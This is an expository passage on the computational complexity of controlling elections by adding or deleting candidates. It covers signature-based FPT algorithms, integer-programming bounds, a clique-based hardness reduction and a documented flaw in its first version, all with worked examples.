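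The algorithm would not work with much less information than this. If it guessed only how many votes p will get, there would be just n + 1 possibilities, and the guess would still determine the limit for the rivals. But the algorithm would then have to choose which voters should vote for p, which can be hard because deleting one candidate may gain p several votes.

For example, suppose p needs two votes. Voters A and B both prefer x and y to p, while voter C prefers only z to p. Deleting x and y wins both A and B. An algorithm that starts with the voter who takes the fewest deletions to win would choose C, and would then need three deletions in total, because winning either A or B still requires deleting both x and y. When there are few voters, an algorithm can avoid this problem by trying every combination of supporters.

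The two-option guess is also not enough when voters approve more than one candidate. Under 2-Approval, a voter gives p a point as long as at most one remaining rival ranks above p. If she prefers ten rivals to p, the controller needs to delete only nine of them and can keep any one. Guessing that she will approve p doesn't determine which rival to keep, so step 1 now involves a choice that it didn't under Plurality. Chen and colleagues prove that constructive control by deleting candidates is already W[1]-hard under 2-Approval.

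### Keeping a candidate from winning

A similar algorithm solves the destructive problem, in which the controller may not delete d. If d does not win, some other candidate must finish with more points. The algorithm therefore also guesses this challenger, r. For each possible r, it does the following:

1. Guess the set V' of voters who will vote for r, leaving out anyone who prefers d to r.
2. Delete every candidate whom a voter in V' prefers to r.
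3. If r now has more points than d and there were at most k deletions, answer yes.

There are fewer than m possible challengers, so the running time is O(m²·n·2^n). With 200 candidates and 20 voters, this comes to about 14 minutes on the same computer, compared with four seconds for the constructive problem.

The algorithm does not need the repeated deletions of the constructive version, because a third candidate who finishes above r also beats d. Deleting that candidate would use up part of the budget and might pass points to d.

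To see why this algorithm is correct, suppose that deleting some set D keeps d from winning. Let r be a candidate who has more points than d after D is deleted, and let V' be the voters who then vote for r. When the algorithm makes this guess, it deletes only members of D in step 2, for the same reason as before. It may not delete all of D, but r already has all the votes of V'. Deleting the rest of D could not lower d's score, so d has no more points than it would have with all of D deleted. Hence r is already ahead of d.

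In the five-voter election in the first section, deleting a and b keeps d from winning. The algorithm finds this solution when it takes p as the challenger and guesses that voters 3, 4 and 5 will vote for p. Voter 3 already votes for p, voter 4 prefers only a to p, and voter 5 prefers only b to p.

Voters 1 and 2 rank d first, so they cannot support a challenger. That leaves eight possible sets of supporters for each of the three challengers, or 24 guesses. All 24 fail with a budget of one deletion.

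Stopping a candidate can be impossible even when making another one win is easy. In the example with v1 to v5, b is the first choice of three of the five voters. A controller who wants p to win can delete a and b. But if she wants to stop b, she is not allowed to delete it, so b keeps its three votes and wins whichever other candidates she deletes.

### Why the problem is still hard with many voters

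Both problems are NP-hard when the number of voters is unlimited. Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove this for the destructive problem by a reduction from Hitting Set, a standard NP-complete problem. In Hitting Set, we are given M elements and N sets of these elements, and must decide whether some h of the elements include at least one from each set.

The translation turns this question into an election with a despised candidate d, a challenger w and one candidate for each element. The controller may delete M − h candidates. The table lists the voters in general and for a small example with elements 1, 2 and 3, sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and h = 1.

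| Top of the ranking | Number of voters | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| d, then w | 2(M − h) + 2N(h + 1) + 4 | 16 |
| w, then d | 2N(h + 1) + 5 | 13 |
| The elements of one set, then d | 2(h + 1) for each set | 4 for each set |
| One element, then w | 2 for each element | 2 for each element |

In the small case, d starts with 16 points and w with 13, and the controller may delete two candidates. No element can get more than ten points, so only w can overtake d. Each deleted element gives w the votes of the two voters who rank that element first and w second. One deletion brings w to only 15 points, but two bring w to 17, which is enough to beat d.

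But the controller has to be careful about which elements she deletes, because if she deletes every element of a set, the four voters for that set move on to d. If she deletes 1 and 3, both sets still contain element 2, so d stays at 16 points and loses. If she deletes 2 and 3 instead, the set {2, 3} has no elements left, and d wins by 20 points to 17.

In general, the controller has to use all her deletions on elements, which leaves h of them in the election. She succeeds exactly when these h elements hit every set. An efficient algorithm for the control problem would therefore also solve Hitting Set efficiently. w's score is always odd and d's is always even, so they never tie, and the proof works under either convention about ties.

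Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had already shown that the constructive problem is NP-hard. The same election can be adapted to prove this with w as the favourite. The controller could now delete d, so the adapted version replaces d with M − h + 1 copies, one more than her budget allows her to delete. Every voter ranks these copies next to each other in the same order.

These hardness results are compatible with the fast algorithms because the constructed elections have many voters. Even the small case has 43. With 100 elements, 100 sets and h = 10, there are 6,989 voters, so trying every subset of voters is infeasible.

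*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) modifies the Hitting Set proof to show that the destructive problem is NP-complete even when the controller may delete as many candidates as she likes. She still has to decide whom to keep, because deleting everyone except d would make d win. The constructive problem becomes trivial without a limit on deletions, because she can delete everyone except p.

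This also rules out efficient approximation unless P = NP. Even an algorithm allowed to delete twice or a hundred times as many candidates as necessary would have to find a way to stop d whenever one exists, which is already NP-complete. With few voters, approximation is unnecessary because trying every challenger and every set of supporters gives the exact minimum. For ten voters and 200 candidates, this takes less than half a second.

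## Stopping a candidate from winning: grouping candidates by how each voter sees them

Guessing a challenger r and the voters who will support r was enough to stop d under Plurality by deleting candidates. That guess leaves much more to decide when the controller adds candidates, because many different newcomers could take a vote from d, and some of them would also take votes from r. It also leaves more to decide when each voter approves or vetoes several candidates. Chen and colleagues sort the candidates into a limited number of types to show that destructive control by adding or deleting candidates is FPT under t-Approval and t-Veto for every fixed t.

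The constructive versions are harder because p has to match or beat every rival, including the newcomers, and a newcomer who takes three votes from the leader may become the new leader. To stop d, the controller only needs one candidate r with more points than d. Once the algorithm has guessed r, it only has to track how the other candidates affect the gap between r and d. It can ignore their own scores, as it could when deleting candidates under Plurality.

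### Signatures

Under t-Approval, a voter gives r a point if she ranks fewer than t candidates above r, and the same goes for d. Another candidate can therefore stand in only three relations to the pair. Chen and colleagues give each relation a digit:

- 3 if the voter ranks the candidate above both r and d
- 2 if she ranks it between them
- 1 if she ranks it below both

The candidate's signature is its list of n digits, one for each voter. In the following example, d and r are registered, and a, b and c could join.

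| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | a | d | b | r | c |
| v2 | b | c | d | r | a |
| v3 | c | r | a | d | b |

Voter v1 ranks a above both r and d, v2 ranks it below both, and v3 ranks it between them, so a has the signature 312. Similarly, b has 231 and c has 133.

With n voters there are 3^n signatures, which is 27 for three voters and 243 for five. Two candidates with the same signature have the same effect on the scores of r and d, so the controller can swap one for the other.

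### Why t copies are enough

Suppose the controller has already added t candidates with the same signature under t-Approval. Adding another one changes neither r's score nor d's, whatever the voter's digit is:

- **Digit 3.** The voter already ranks t newcomers above both r and d, so neither gets her point. One more newcomer makes no difference.
- **Digit 2.** Whichever of r and d she ranks lower already has t newcomers above it and gets no point. The newcomers are all below the other one, so they do not affect it.
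- **Digit 1.** The newcomers are below both and affect neither.

The same argument works for t-Veto if we read the rankings from the bottom. A newcomer whom a voter ranks below r can keep that voter from vetoing r, and t such newcomers certainly do.

For each challenger, the algorithm can therefore keep t unregistered candidates with each signature and discard the rest. That leaves at most t·3^n of them, however many there were at the start.

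The algorithm also needs to keep only a few registered candidates. Under t-Approval, adding candidates can only push the others down the voters' rankings, so a registered candidate with no points will never gain any, and the algorithm can drop it. The n voters give out t·n points in total, so at most t·n registered candidates remain.

Under t-Veto, the problem can be decided immediately if some registered candidate has no vetoes. If d has a veto, that candidate already beats d. Otherwise d always wins, because added candidates can only take vetoes away from registered ones, so d never gets a veto.

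The algorithm has replaced one large election with fewer than m small ones, one for each challenger. The size of each small election depends only on n and t, so the algorithm can solve it by trying every set of newcomers. It never needs to add more than t·n newcomers, because one who gets no points (or no vetoes, under t-Veto) can be left out without changing the scores of r and d. This leaves roughly (t·3^n)^(t·n) sets to try. For Plurality with three voters, that is at most about 20,000 sets per challenger, even if a million candidates could be added. With five voters, it rises to about 8·10^11.

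### A faster method for Plurality

Trying every set wastes time, because many sets have the same effect on r and d. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a table with one entry for each possible effect.

Under Plurality, only first place counts, so a simpler signature is enough. It has a 1 for each voter who ranks the newcomer above all the registered candidates and a 0 for every other voter. In the example, a has the signature 100, b has 010 and c has 011.

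A set of newcomers has a signature too, with a 1 for each voter who ranks at least one of them above all the registered candidates. To merge two sets, we take the larger digit in each place of their signatures. For example, merging a and c gives 111. The merged signature determines the scores of r and d, because a voter with a 1 votes for one of the newcomers and a voter with a 0 votes as she did before.

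For each of the 2^n signatures, the table stores the size of the smallest set of newcomers that produces it:

1. Start with the empty set, which means entering 0 for the all-zero signature and leaving the other entries blank.
2. Take the newcomers one at a time. Merge each newcomer's signature with every signature that already has an entry, and add one to the number stored there. Enter the result under the merged signature, unless a number at least as small is already there.
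3. When all the newcomers are done, find the smallest number among the signatures that put r ahead of d. If it is at most k, answer yes.

In the example, d starts with the votes of v1 and v2, and r with the vote of v3. The table fills up as follows.

| Signature | Start | After a | After b | After c | Votes for d | Votes for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | – | – | – | – | 2 | 0 |
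| 010 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | – | – | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only the signature 110 puts r ahead of d, and it requires adding both a and b. Then a, b and r have one vote each and d has none. Adding just a or just b leaves d tied for first, so d still wins.

Adding a and c gives the signature 111, and so does adding all three newcomers. The table stores only the smaller number of newcomers, two. This is enough because two sets with the same signature give r and d the same scores, and still do after the controller adds the same further newcomer to both.

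The challenger may also be a newcomer. In that case the algorithm first adds it to the election, lowers the budget by one, and treats it as registered from then on. In the example, c is a better challenger than r. If the controller adds only c, then c gets the votes of v2 and v3 and beats d by two votes to one.

For each newcomer, the algorithm goes through 2^n signatures of n digits each, so filling the table takes O(m·n·2^n) steps.

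The O(m·n·2^n) time that Chen and colleagues give for the whole problem covers only one table. The registered challengers can share a table, since the signatures do not depend on which of them is r. Each unregistered challenger needs its own table, because adding it to the registered candidates changes the signatures. The total time is O(m²·n·2^n), the same as for stopping d by deleting candidates, so the problem is still FPT.

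### Approving or vetoing several candidates

When voters approve t candidates, the algorithm must track how many newcomers each voter ranks above r and d. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of table, but with t numbers for each voter. The first is the number of newcomers she ranks above all the registered candidates. The second is the number she ranks below exactly one registered candidate, and so on up to t − 1 registered candidates.

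To merge two sets of newcomers, we add their numbers. We cap each sum at t, because t newcomers already use up all of a voter's points. Each of the t·n numbers then has t + 1 possible values, so the table has (t + 1)^(t·n) entries. Filling it takes O(m·n·t·(t + 1)^(t·n)) steps.

The following election is based on an example by Chen and colleagues for 2-Approval. The registered candidates are d, r and e, and the newcomers are a, b and c.

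| Voter | Ranking | Numbers for a | Numbers for c | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | d, c, a, e, b, r | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| v2 | b, c, r, d, e, a | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| v3 | a, c, d, r, b, e | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

Before anyone joins, d has three points, r has two and e has one. We can work out from the merged numbers what happens if a and c both join. v1 still ranks d first, so d keeps the point from v1. v2 now has one newcomer above r and d, which moves r to second place and d to third, so only r gets a point from v2. v3 has both newcomers above everyone else, so neither r nor d gets a point from v3.

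That leaves r and d with one point each. Adding a and c makes c win with three points, though Chen and colleagues mistakenly say that r wins. No set of newcomers puts r ahead of d in this election. The algorithm succeeds when it guesses c as the challenger, and the controller then has to add only c.

The next table compares the number of sets in the brute-force search with the number of table entries, for a single challenger.

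| Approvals per voter | Voters | Sets to try, about | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20,000 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 8·10^11 | 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 2·10^10 | 729 |
| 2 | 5 | 7·10^26 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 3 | 2·10^17 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 5 | 9·10^42 | 1.1 billion |

The same method solves t-Veto in the same time. The algorithm reads each ranking from the bottom and counts vetoes instead of points, so r must now receive fewer vetoes than d.

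### Deleting candidates

When the controller deletes candidates, a few candidates with each signature are no longer enough. Even with very few voters, she may have to delete 99 out of 100 candidates with the same signature for r to gain a single point under 2-Approval.

It still matters only how many candidates with each signature she deletes, not which ones. Chen and colleagues find these numbers with an integer linear program that has 3^n unknowns, one for each signature.

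Take the following election under 2-Approval.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | d | x | r | y | z |
| v2 | d | y | r | x | z |
| v3 | x | r | z | d | y |

Here d and x win with two points each, while r has one. Deleting other candidates never takes a point away from d, so r can beat d only if all three voters give r a point and v3 still gives none to d.

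The algorithm first guesses which of r and d each voter will approve after the deletions. A voter may approve both, only the one she prefers, or neither. Chen and colleagues list "only r" and "only d" separately, which gives four options per voter and at most 4^n guesses for n voters. They then discard guesses that contradict a voter's ranking or do not put r ahead of d.

Each guess translates into conditions on the candidates who stay, not counting r and d themselves.

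| Guess for a voter | Candidates who must stay |
|---|---|
| She approves both | At most t − 2 above the lower of r and d |
| She approves only the one she prefers | At most t − 1 above both, and at least t − 1 above the lower one |
| She approves neither | At least t above both |

The program also requires the controller to delete at most k candidates in total and, for each signature, no more candidates than have that signature. All these conditions are linear inequalities.

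In the example, the right guess is that v1 and v2 approve both r and d, while v3 approves r but not d. Since t = 2, no candidate may remain between d and r in v1's ranking, so x must be removed. For the same reason, y must be removed because of v2's ranking. But at least one candidate besides r must remain above d in v3's ranking, and with x gone this can only be z.

Deleting x and y gives r three points and d two. If the controller deleted z as well, v3 would approve d, and r and d would tie. So, as under Plurality, deleting more candidates can ruin a solution, but here the controller also has to choose which rivals to keep to stop d from gaining points.

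For t-Veto, the algorithm reverses all the rankings and looks for a solution in which r has fewer vetoes than d.

### What the running time means for three voters

By Lenstra's theorem, integer linear programming is FPT in the number of unknowns. The program here has 3^n unknowns, so deletion under t-Approval and t-Veto is FPT in n. Chen and colleagues give the running time as O*(m·4^n·(3^n)^(3^n)), where O* omits polynomial factors.

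For three voters, this FPT algorithm has 27 unknowns and 64 guesses, so with 200 candidates a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 10^26 years. An XP algorithm that guesses which two candidates each voter will approve after the deletions has a far better guarantee in this case. It takes on the order of m^(2n)·m·n steps, or about 14 months on the same computer.

These figures are upper bounds, and integer programs often take much less time in practice. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. A direct algorithm takes O(2^m·m²·n) steps, but integer programming is much faster on practical inputs, even though its guaranteed running time is significantly worse. Ordinary software may well solve a program with 27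 unknowns easily.

Bredereck and colleagues nevertheless made replacing such integer programs with direct algorithms the first of their nine research challenges. They argue that results based on Lenstra's theorem may do little more than classify a problem as FPT, and give less insight into its structure than direct algorithms do. Their challenge concerns elections with few candidates, where the running times have often been double-exponential too. *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time* (2018) addresses this challenge. Chen and colleagues left open whether a direct FPT algorithm exists for deleting candidates when there are few voters.

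### Deleting candidates without integer programming

Nobody seems to have published an answer to this question, but for fixed t the table method answers it by tracking the candidates who stay instead of those who are removed.

For a given challenger r, the algorithm starts with an election between only r and d. It records the places of r and d in each voter's ranking, writing "out" for any place below t. It then goes through the other candidates one at a time, in any order, and either keeps or deletes each one. If it keeps a candidate, that candidate's signature determines how the record changes. For a voter with digit 3, both r and d move down one place. For a voter with digit 2, only the lower of the two moves down, and for a voter with digit 1, neither does. If it deletes a candidate, the record stays the same and the number of deletions rises by one.

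For each possible record, the table stores the smallest number of deletions that leads to it. At the end, the algorithm looks for a record reachable with at most k deletions in which r has more points than d.

The method is correct for the same reason as the one for adding candidates. If two sets of survivors have the same record, each of r and d has the same score in both, and this stays true after any further candidate joins both sets. Recording "out" without the exact place is safe because a candidate below place t never moves up as others join.

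In the example with x, y and z, the algorithm starts with r and d at three points each. If only z stays, which takes two deletions, d drops out of v3's top two and r leads three points to two. If x stays, keeping or deleting z doesn't change the record, so the table stores only the smaller number of deletions, which comes from keeping both. No record with fewer than two deletions puts r ahead.

With t = 2, each voter has four possible entries. If she prefers r to d, for example, then r is first and d second, r is first and d is out, r is second and d is out, or both are out. For general t, each voter has t(t + 1)/2 + 1 possible entries. The table therefore has (t(t + 1)/2 + 1)^n entries, and trying every challenger takes O(m²·n·(t(t + 1)/2 + 1)^n) steps. When t = 1 this is O(m²·n·2^n), the same as the direct algorithm for Plurality in the previous section.

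Under 2-Approval with 200 candidates, the method takes about eight milliseconds for three voters and seven minutes for ten. It also works for t-Veto, counting places from the bottom.

The shorter record would also speed up destructive control by adding candidates. With three approvals and five voters, the table for one challenger would have 16,807 entries instead of 1.1 billion. But the record depends on r, so even the registered challengers could no longer share a table.

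### When voters approve many candidates

The direct method is fast only if t is small. If each of five voters approves 50 of 200 candidates, it takes about 20,000 years. The integer program has 3^n unknowns however many candidates each voter approves, because t appears only as a constant in the inequalities. Deletion is therefore FPT in n even when t is part of the input, though faster algorithms for it would still help.

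Most of these algorithms use the same geometric idea as Lenstra's. The solutions of the inequalities, including fractional ones, form a region with one dimension for each unknown. If the region is wide in every direction, it contains a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. If it is narrow in some direction, a few parallel slices contain all its whole-number points, and the algorithm can search each slice separately, with one dimension fewer.

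Lenstra's method takes 2^(O(u²)) steps for u unknowns, apart from polynomial factors. Kannan reduced this to u^(O(u)) in the 1980s. Later work mostly improved the constant in the exponent until 2023, when *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming*, by Reis and Rothvoss, gave a randomized algorithm that takes (log 2u)^(O(u)) steps. With u = 3^n, this lowers the bound for deletion from (3^n)^(O(3^n)) to n^(O(3^n)).

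That is a large improvement when n is large, but perhaps none for three voters. With 27 unknowns, the new bound is below 27^27 only if the hidden constant in the exponent is less than about 2.4. According to *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission* (2026), it is still open whether 2^(O(u)) steps are enough. Even if they are, the bound would be 2^(O(3^n)), still double-exponential in the number of voters.

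Counting the inequalities helps more than counting the unknowns. If the program for deletion minimizes the number of deletions instead of checking the budget, it has at most two inequalities per voter, apart from the upper and lower limits on each unknown. For programs with few equations and small coefficients, *Proximity results and faster algorithms for Integer Programming using the Steinitz Lemma* (Eisenbrand and Weismantel, 2017) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the number of unknowns.

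To apply their algorithm, we turn each inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable. This gives at most 2n equations, with all coefficients equal to 0, 1 or −1. Apart from constants in the base, the main factor in the running time becomes (2n)^((2n + 1)²), so the whole bound is n^(O(n²)). The following comparison of the main factors shows that this is no longer double-exponential.

| Voters | (3^n)^(3^n) | (2n)^((2n + 1)²) |
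|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4·10^38 | 1·10^38 |
| 4 | 4·10^154 | 1·10^73 |
| 5 | 5·10^579 | 1·10^121 |

The exponent in this method grows with the square of the number of equations. Chen, Mao and Zhang (2026) settled a long-standing question in *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost N^(2d) Time* by making the exponent grow only linearly. Here N is the largest coefficient and d is the number of equations. *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming* (2026) lowers the exponent from about 2d to about 1.96d. GPT-6.2 Astra produced this follow-up with almost no human input.

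Neither result improves the bound for deletion. Both treat the number of equations as fixed, and their running times include a constant factor that grows with that number at an unspecified rate. For deletion, the number of equations grows with the number of voters, while the coefficients are as small as possible, so this factor could account for almost all of the running time.

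## Adding candidates under Plurality: guessing works only for a fixed number of voters

To make p win by deleting candidates under Plurality, an algorithm only has to guess which voters will support p, because the controller must delete any rival who has too many votes. She has more choice when adding candidates, and must pick newcomers who take enough votes from the leader without any of them taking so many that they become the new leader.

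In the following election, p and d are registered, x, y and z could join, and the controller may add two of them.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | p | d | x | y | z |
| v2 | p | d | x | y | z |
| v3 | x | d | p | y | z |
| v4 | x | d | p | y | z |
| v5 | y | x | z | d | p |
| v6 | d | p | x | y | z |

Before any new candidates join, d leads p by four votes to two. None of them can take a vote from p, so p keeps its two votes and wins only if no other candidate has more than two.

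| Added | p | d | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| x | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | – |
| x and z | 2 | 1 | 3 | – | 0 |
| y and z | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 0 |
| x and y | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |

Adding x takes three votes from d, but x then wins with three votes. Adding z along with x changes nothing, but adding y along with x moves v5's vote from x to y, and p wins in a tie with x.

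Correctly guessing that v1 and v2 will support p doesn't determine which newcomers to add. Neither does the signature table from the destructive problem, which records only which voters will vote for a newcomer. These are v3, v4 and v5 in all three cases that include x. The table is enough for a controller who wants to stop d, since x alone beats d. But if she wants p to win, she also needs to know how the newcomers split those three votes.

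### Guessing every voter's choice

Chen and colleagues therefore guess which candidate each voter will vote for. For each guess, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add every unregistered candidate who appears in the guess.
2. Check that there are at most k of them, and that each voter prefers her guessed candidate to everyone else now in the election.
3. Count the votes. If p wins, answer yes.

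In the example, the successful guess is p, p, x, x, y, d. With six voters and five candidates, there are 5^6 = 15,625 guesses. In general there are m^n guesses, and the running time is O(m^n·m·n).

Under t-Approval, the algorithm guesses each voter's top t candidates, which takes O(m^(tn)·m·n) steps. Five voters under 2-Approval thus require as many guesses as ten voters under Plurality. The same method works for t-Veto, where the algorithm guesses each voter's bottom t candidates, and for deleting candidates. All these constructive problems are therefore in XP.

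For adding candidates under Plurality, a simpler algorithm tries every set of at most n − 1 newcomers. Larger sets are unnecessary because the controller can leave out any newcomer who gets no votes, and p needs at least one vote to win. With five voters and 200 candidates, of whom only p and d are registered, there are about 63 million sets to try. At a billion steps a second, checking them takes about a minute, compared with four days for guessing every choice. But with ten voters it takes about 70 years, because the number of sets still grows roughly like m^(n−1).

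### Guessing who will vote together

Before choosing which candidates to add, an algorithm can guess which voters will vote for added candidates, and which of these voters will vote for the same one. There are 203 possible guesses for five voters and 678,570 for ten, regardless of the number of candidates.

Each such guess determines the result, because the remaining voters vote for their favourite registered candidates. The algorithm counts the votes and discards the guess if p doesn't win or if more than k groups of voters need a newcomer.

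What remains is to find a newcomer for each group. In the example, the right guess puts v3 and v4 in one group and v5 in another, while v1, v2 and v6 stay with p and d. A newcomer suits a group under two conditions:

- Everyone in the group prefers the newcomer to all the registered candidates.
- Nobody who stays with a registered candidate prefers the newcomer to that candidate.

Only x suits the first group, while x, y and z all suit the second.

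Each voter must also prefer the newcomer chosen for her own group to those chosen for the other groups. Here x and y meet this condition, but x and z do not, because v5 prefers x to z and would vote for x.

Whether two newcomers fit together does not depend on who else joins. We can therefore draw a network with a point for each suitable newcomer in each group, and link two points from different groups if the newcomers fit together. The algorithm must then find a clique, a set of points that are all linked to one another, with one point from each group.

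An FPT algorithm for Clique would therefore give one for adding candidates, and a faster clique algorithm would also speed up adding candidates. Chen, Chor and colleagues, in *Tight Lower Bounds for Certain Parameterized NP-Hard Problems*, cite a method that uses fast matrix multiplication to find a clique of size h among N points in about N^(0.8h) steps. Since there are at most n − 1 newcomers to find, this lowers the degree of the polynomial for control from n − 1 to about 0.8(n − 1), which still grows in proportion to the number of voters.

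Chen, Faliszewski and their co-authors prove that the networks arising from a few voters' rankings are not a special kind in which cliques are easy to find. They do this by turning an arbitrary network into an election.

### Turning a network into an election

The proof starts from Multi-Coloured Clique, a W[1]-complete variant of Clique. The input is a network whose points, called vertices, each have one of h colours, and whose links, called edges, join only vertices of different colours. The problem is to find h vertices, one of each colour, such that every two of them are joined by an edge.

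Chen and colleagues give an example with two red vertices (r1 and r2), two green (g1 and g2) and two blue (b1 and b2). The edges are r1–g1, r1–g2, r2–g2, r1–b2, g1–b1 and g2–b2. The only clique of size three consists of r1, g2 and b2.

In the election, only p and d are registered. The unregistered candidates are:

- a vertex candidate for each vertex;
- two edge candidates for each edge, one for each direction, so that r1–g2 gives r1g2 and g2r1.

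The example has 18 unregistered candidates. The budget is h², enough for one vertex candidate of each colour and one edge candidate for each ordered pair of colours. With three colours, that is three vertex candidates and six edge candidates, nine in total.

There are four groups of voters.

| Group | Voters | Candidates they prefer to d | Number of voters | With h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One for each colour | Vertices of that colour | h | 3 |
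| 2 | h − 1 for each ordered pair of colours | Edge candidates between the two colours, in both directions | h(h − 1)² | 12 |
| 3 | Two for each ordered pair of colours | Vertices of the first colour, and edge candidates from the first colour to the second | 2h(h − 1) | 12 |
| 4 | h who rank d first and h who rank p first | For those who rank p first, only p matters | 2h | 6 |

Everyone in the first three groups ranks p last. There are h³ + 2h voters in total, or 33 in the example. Before any candidate joins, d has 30 votes and p has three.

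The exact order of the candidates matters in groups 2 and 3. These are the rankings for red and green, down to d:

| Group | Ordered pair | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green | 2 | r1g1, g1r1, r1g2, g2r1, r2g2, g2r2, d |
| 2 | Green, red | 2 | g1r1, r1g1, g2r1, r1g2, g2r2, r2g2, d |
| 3 | Red, green | 1 | r1, r1g1, r1g2, r2, r2g2, d |
| 3 | Red, green | 1 | r1g1, r1g2, r1, r2g2, r2, d |
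| 3 | Green, red | 1 | g1, g1r1, g2, g2r1, g2r2, d |
| 3 | Green, red | 1 | g1r1, g1, g2r1, g2r2, g2, d |

In group 2, the two candidates for an edge are always next to each other, and the order of the colours determines which comes first. In group 3, each vertex is next to its own edge candidates. One of the two voters ranks the vertex above them, and the other ranks it below them.

Now suppose the controller adds the vertex candidates r1, g2 and b2 and the six edge candidates between them. The votes are then as follows.

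| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 3 vertex candidates | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Each of the 6 edge candidates | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

All eleven candidates tie, so p is a winner. For any h, adding a clique in this way gives every candidate exactly h votes.

### Why only a clique works

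The proof in the other direction relies on the budget being just large enough. Since p always has exactly h votes, no other candidate may have more than h. The h voters in group 4 who rank d first will always vote for d, so newcomers must take all h³ votes in the other three groups. The controller can add at most h² newcomers, and each may take at most h votes, so she must add exactly h² newcomers and each must get exactly h votes.

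The groups then determine which newcomers she adds. The argument assumes that h is at least 3, since smaller cliques are trivial to find.

1. **One vertex of each colour.** The group 1 voter for a colour votes for d unless a vertex candidate of that colour joins. The controller therefore needs at least one vertex candidate for each colour.
2. **Two edge candidates for each pair of colours.** For any two colours, group 2 has 2(h − 1) voters, and only edge candidates between those colours can take their votes from d. Since 2(h − 1) is more than h, one such candidate is not enough. Two for each pair, together with one vertex candidate for each colour, use up the whole budget.
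3. **Both from the same edge.** If the two edge candidates belong to different edges, all 2(h − 1) voters prefer the one whose edge comes earlier, and that candidate gets too many votes. They must therefore be the two directions of a single edge. Each then gets h − 1 votes from group 2 and needs exactly one more, which can only come from group 3.
4. **The edge joins the chosen vertices.** Take the two group 3 voters for red and green. If the edge candidate from red to green starts at the chosen red vertex, one of these voters votes for the vertex and the other for the edge candidate. If it starts at the other red vertex, both prefer the same newcomer, so the edge candidate gets two votes or none instead of one. The edge must therefore start at the chosen red vertex. The voters for green and red similarly ensure that it ends at the chosen green vertex.

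Every two of the chosen vertices therefore share an edge, so they form a clique.

In the example, suppose the controller chooses r2 instead of r1. The vertices r2 and b2 do not share an edge, but she still needs two edge candidates between red and blue, so she must add the only two, r1b2 and b2r1. Both group 3 voters for red and blue rank r1b2 above r2, so r1b2 gets four votes and beats p. This choice would be good enough if she only wanted to stop d from winning, since d has three votes.

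The construction takes polynomial time, and the number of voters depends only on h, so adding candidates under Plurality is W[1]-hard. The problem is still W[1]-hard under the older convention, in which p must win alone. If we add one voter who ranks p first, p has h + 1 votes and wins alone exactly when no other candidate has more than h.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to t-Approval by giving each voter t − 1 extra registered candidates, whom she ranks first and all other voters rank last. These candidates take up t − 1 of her t approvals, so her remaining approval works like a Plurality vote. Chen and colleagues also adapt the construction to Veto.

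### A flaw in the first version

Chen and colleagues first published the proof with different group 2 rankings. The voters for red and green ranked only the candidates leading from red to green above d, and other voters ranked those leading from green to red above d. With these rankings, the two chosen edge candidates could come from different edges.

Maushagen and Rothe noticed this in 2016, in *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections*. Their counterexample to the reduction is a network that has three colours and no clique of size three, but where p can still win after nine additions.

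The same thing happens if we remove the edge r1–g2 from the example. No clique of size three is left, but r1 still shares an edge with the green vertex g1, and g2 shares one with the red vertex r2. The controller can add r1, g2 and b2 as before and use r1g1 and g2r2 as the edge candidates between red and green. In the first version, each of these edge candidates gets two votes from group 2 and one from group 3, so every candidate has three votes and p wins. The proof ensured only that each chosen vertex had some neighbour of every other colour, but that neighbour need not be the vertex the controller chose.

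Maushagen and Rothe repaired the proof by placing the two candidates for each edge next to each other in the group 2 rankings. All four group 2 voters for red and green then prefer r1g1 to g2r2. With its vote from group 3, r1g1 has five votes, so p loses. The repair needs no extra voters or candidates, so the theorem holds as stated. Chen and colleagues adopted the repair in their full version.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis added

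Until October 2026, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than FPT ≠ W[1], to estimate how fast the degree of the polynomial has to grow. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999.

ETH concerns 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition allows three alternatives, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions. With s variables, there are 2^s choices to try. Under ETH, every algorithm still needs exponential time in the worst case, at least 2^(cs) steps for some constant c > 0.

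*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that ETH implied that no algorithm finds a clique of size h among N vertices in time f(h)·N^(o(h)), where o(h) is any exponent that grows more slowly than h. The exponent would have to grow in proportion to h, as it does when an algorithm tries every set of h vertices.

ETH implied much less about control, because the reduction turns a clique of size h into an election with h³ + 2h voters.

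| Size of clique | Voters | Budget |
|---|---|---|
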